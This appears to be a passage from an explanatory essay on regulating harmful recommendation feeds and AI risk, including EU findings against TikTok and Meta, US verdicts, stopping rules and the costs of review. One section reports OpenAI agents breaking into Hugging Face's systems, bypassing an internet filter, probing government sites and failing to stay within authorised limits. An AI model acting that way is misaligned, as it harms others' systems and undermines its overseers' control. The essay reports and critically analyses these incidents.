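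Isola argues that the evidence does not support that rating. TikTok's main safeguard is *dispersion*, which spaces out similar videos that are within the rules. But to support the rating, TikTok cited its removals of videos that broke the rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Those figures don't show whether a user still gets a fifth sad video in a row. TikTok also did not state how much repetition it tolerates, and it measured its user controls by how many people used them, not by whether they worked. Even if the evidence supported it, a "Medium" rating would be too vague to decide between A and B, since it could describe either.

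On 6 November 2026 the European Commission announced its preliminary finding that TikTok had not adequately assessed or reduced this risk. Martin reports that investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, focusing on videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. They found that dispersion did not work and that refreshing the feed helped only briefly. The Commission wants regular tests of the algorithm and less reliance on viewing time, according to Report's *TikTok's algorithms deemed dangerous to mental health of EU users* (2026). TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

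The Commission had already made preliminary findings about *addictive design*, features that encourage compulsive use. It objected in February to TikTok's endless scrolling, and in July to similar features of Facebook and Instagram. Duffy (2026), in *Facebook and Instagram's 'addictive design' may violate European law, EU Commission finds*, reports that the Commission found Meta's time reminders too easy to dismiss and its parental controls too demanding for many parents. Meta disagreed, pointing out that parents can now limit a teenager to 15 minutes a day. The maximum fine is 6 per cent of a company's global revenue, which for Meta could exceed $12 billion.

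Final decisions may take a long time. In *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Isola says that appeals in earlier cases took a year or more.

The Commission has also proposed a simpler rule. Its draft KIDS Act, introduced in September 2026, would forbid platforms from relying on engagement signals alone to recommend content to children. This sets a fixed limit on the objective instead of on the harm, so a regulator could enforce it without proving that a feed had hurt anyone. But a platform could comply by adding one weak signal to its ranking and leave children no better off.

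### Verdicts and settlements

American courts have dealt with similar products after the harm occurred. According to Duffy's summary, two juries ruled in 2026 that Meta had intentionally addicted and harmed young users. One was probably the Los Angeles jury from the first section. Intention would not matter under Hand's formula, since a company can neglect a cheap precaution without wanting to hurt anyone. But a company that intended the compulsion cannot defend the harm as an unforeseen accident.

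Juries decide whether a company is liable for particular injuries, not how many injuries a feed may cause next year, and a company that can afford the damages may prefer to pay them and keep its design. Settlements can change the design itself, as with the daily limit that Meta accepted in California. Martin reports that Commission officials thought TikTok's settlement in Alabama did not address the recommendation system as deeply as their own case.

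### A developer stops itself

A developer can also refuse a risk before a court or regulator intervenes. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it also held back its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August.

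In September an OpenAI agent in training got past an internet filter and consulted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) reports that the company would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

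These decisions resemble a fixed limit more than a cost–benefit test, because OpenAI did not argue that a useful enough model may exceed its authority. They also delayed OpenAI in a competitive market, which suggests that it took the risk seriously. But outsiders cannot check standards such as being "confident" or staying within limits "reliably". A model could be called reliable for staying within its limits in 99.9 per cent of tasks and still exceed its authority about 1,000 times a day if it carried out a million tasks daily.

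OpenAI also chose the standard, ran the tests and can decide when to resume. An outside engineer might have set the same limit, but OpenAI can relax its own limit when a rival gets ahead, and the people who bear the risk have no say in that.

### Who may set the trade-off

Consent is the simplest way to give people a say. If adults understand the risks of Design A and still prefer it to B, a company has a stronger case for offering it to them. But consent covers only what people could have expected. In another of ACM's worked cases, a researcher called Quinn builds a tool that links genetic results, medical diagnoses and social media posts, with names removed, from people who opted in. Quinn wants to publish the code so that others can check it, but this could help someone identify the patients, and ACM doubts that the patients could have foreseen that risk when they agreed. Users' consent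 also doesn't give a say to outsiders such as the restaurant owner.

Disclosure makes consent possible and lets outsiders object. To be useful, it has to include the figures on which the choice depends. A company that disclosed only that Design A benefits 10 million people would be telling the truth, but users would also need to know about the 1,000 harms and about Design B.

Compensation gives victims something back and can also change the company's choice. If a company profits from every unit of benefit and has to pay the full cost of every serious harm, it will choose B whenever a harm costs more than 250 units, as a cost–benefit test requires. But if only one victim in ten manages to claim, B saves the company the cost of only 80 harms, so it will keep A until a harm costs more than 2,500 units. The second figure is probably more realistic, because victims of a feed may find it hard to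 prove what caused their injuries.

Outside reviewers can catch harms that victims cannot prove, but they need the right expertise. ACM warns that Quinn's ethics board might not realise that releasing the code could amount to releasing the data.

A reviewer also needs a rule for cases where the evidence is unclear. In discrimination law, applicants have to find a less harmful alternative, although the employer knows far more about what is possible. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, would reverse this burden for systems that use machine learning to predict individuals' futures and make decisions about them. Developers could not proceed unless they satisfactorily showed that such a system is not harmful.

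Wang and colleagues imagine an American state that replaces its minimum driving age with a prediction of each applicant's accident risk. The state expects 15 per cent fewer accidents among teenagers and 10 per cent more young drivers. But the developers used speeding violations as a proxy for risk, so the system works less well than they hoped. Families move to richer neighbourhoods to improve their scores, and teenagers who pass start to drive less carefully because they believe they are safe. A reviewer who accepted the state's forecast would have approved the system for a benefit that soon disappeared. Wang and colleagues also examined eight real applications and found at least partial evidence of each of their seven objections in every one.

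Someone still has to give reviewers their mandate. In *A Right to Constructive Optimization*, Naudts, Helberger and colleagues (2025) argue that people have a claim, as democratic citizens and not only as consumers, to have the largest platforms respect their interests when optimising. On this view, a platform's customers cannot settle the trade-off alone, because its feed also affects public life. A legislature could set the limits, and reviewers could then check whether a particular design stays within them.

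### When to stop, and what waiting costs

Approval before launch relies on estimates, so a company also needs a rule for stopping the system if those estimates prove wrong. ACM's code says that a system whose future risks nobody can reliably predict should not go into use unless its risks are reassessed frequently. The best time to set the stopping rule is before launch, when nobody yet has a successful product to defend.

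The company expects design B to seriously harm about 17 people a month. It could commit to pausing the feed if it receives more than 30 reports in any month. If its estimate is right and the cases are independent, the rule will cause a false alarm in only about one month in a thousand. If the feed is as harmful as A, with 83 cases a month, the rule will almost certainly stop it in the first month. But the rule works only if people report the harms promptly. If one victim in five does so, a feed as harmful as A will produce about 17 reports a month, the same number the company expected from B.

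A company may want to keep some users on the old design to measure what a safeguard achieves. Martin reports that when TikTok made changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects, it withheld them from a control group of about 10 per cent of its users. One of them was Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. This does not prove that the changes would have saved him. Medical researchers often use control groups too, but they tell the participants, and an independent committee can end a trial early if one group is doing much worse.

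All these duties take time, and people lose benefits while they wait. Suppose a review would take a month and would certainly lead the company to replace A with B. If a serious harm counts as 1,000 units, A has a net benefit of 9 million units a year and B has 9.6 million. The delay loses a month of B's benefit, or 800,000 units, and B gains 600,000 a year over A, so the review is worthwhile only if the company would otherwise have used A for more than 16 months. For a feed that the company replaces every few months, a full review each time would do more harm than good.

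The result changes if the harms are as large as 10,000 units each. A then has no net benefit, so delaying it loses nothing, and the review produces a net gain as soon as B is running. The objection to delay is therefore weakest when the possible harm is largest relative to the benefit, and much stronger for a car that is already safer than a human driver.

A company can reduce what is lost by waiting if it starts with a small group of users, but rare harms take time to show up in a small group. In a trial with 100,000 users, design A would seriously harm about ten people in a year and design B about two. After one month, the most likely number of victims is zero for either design, and the company would have learned almost nothing about which one it was running.
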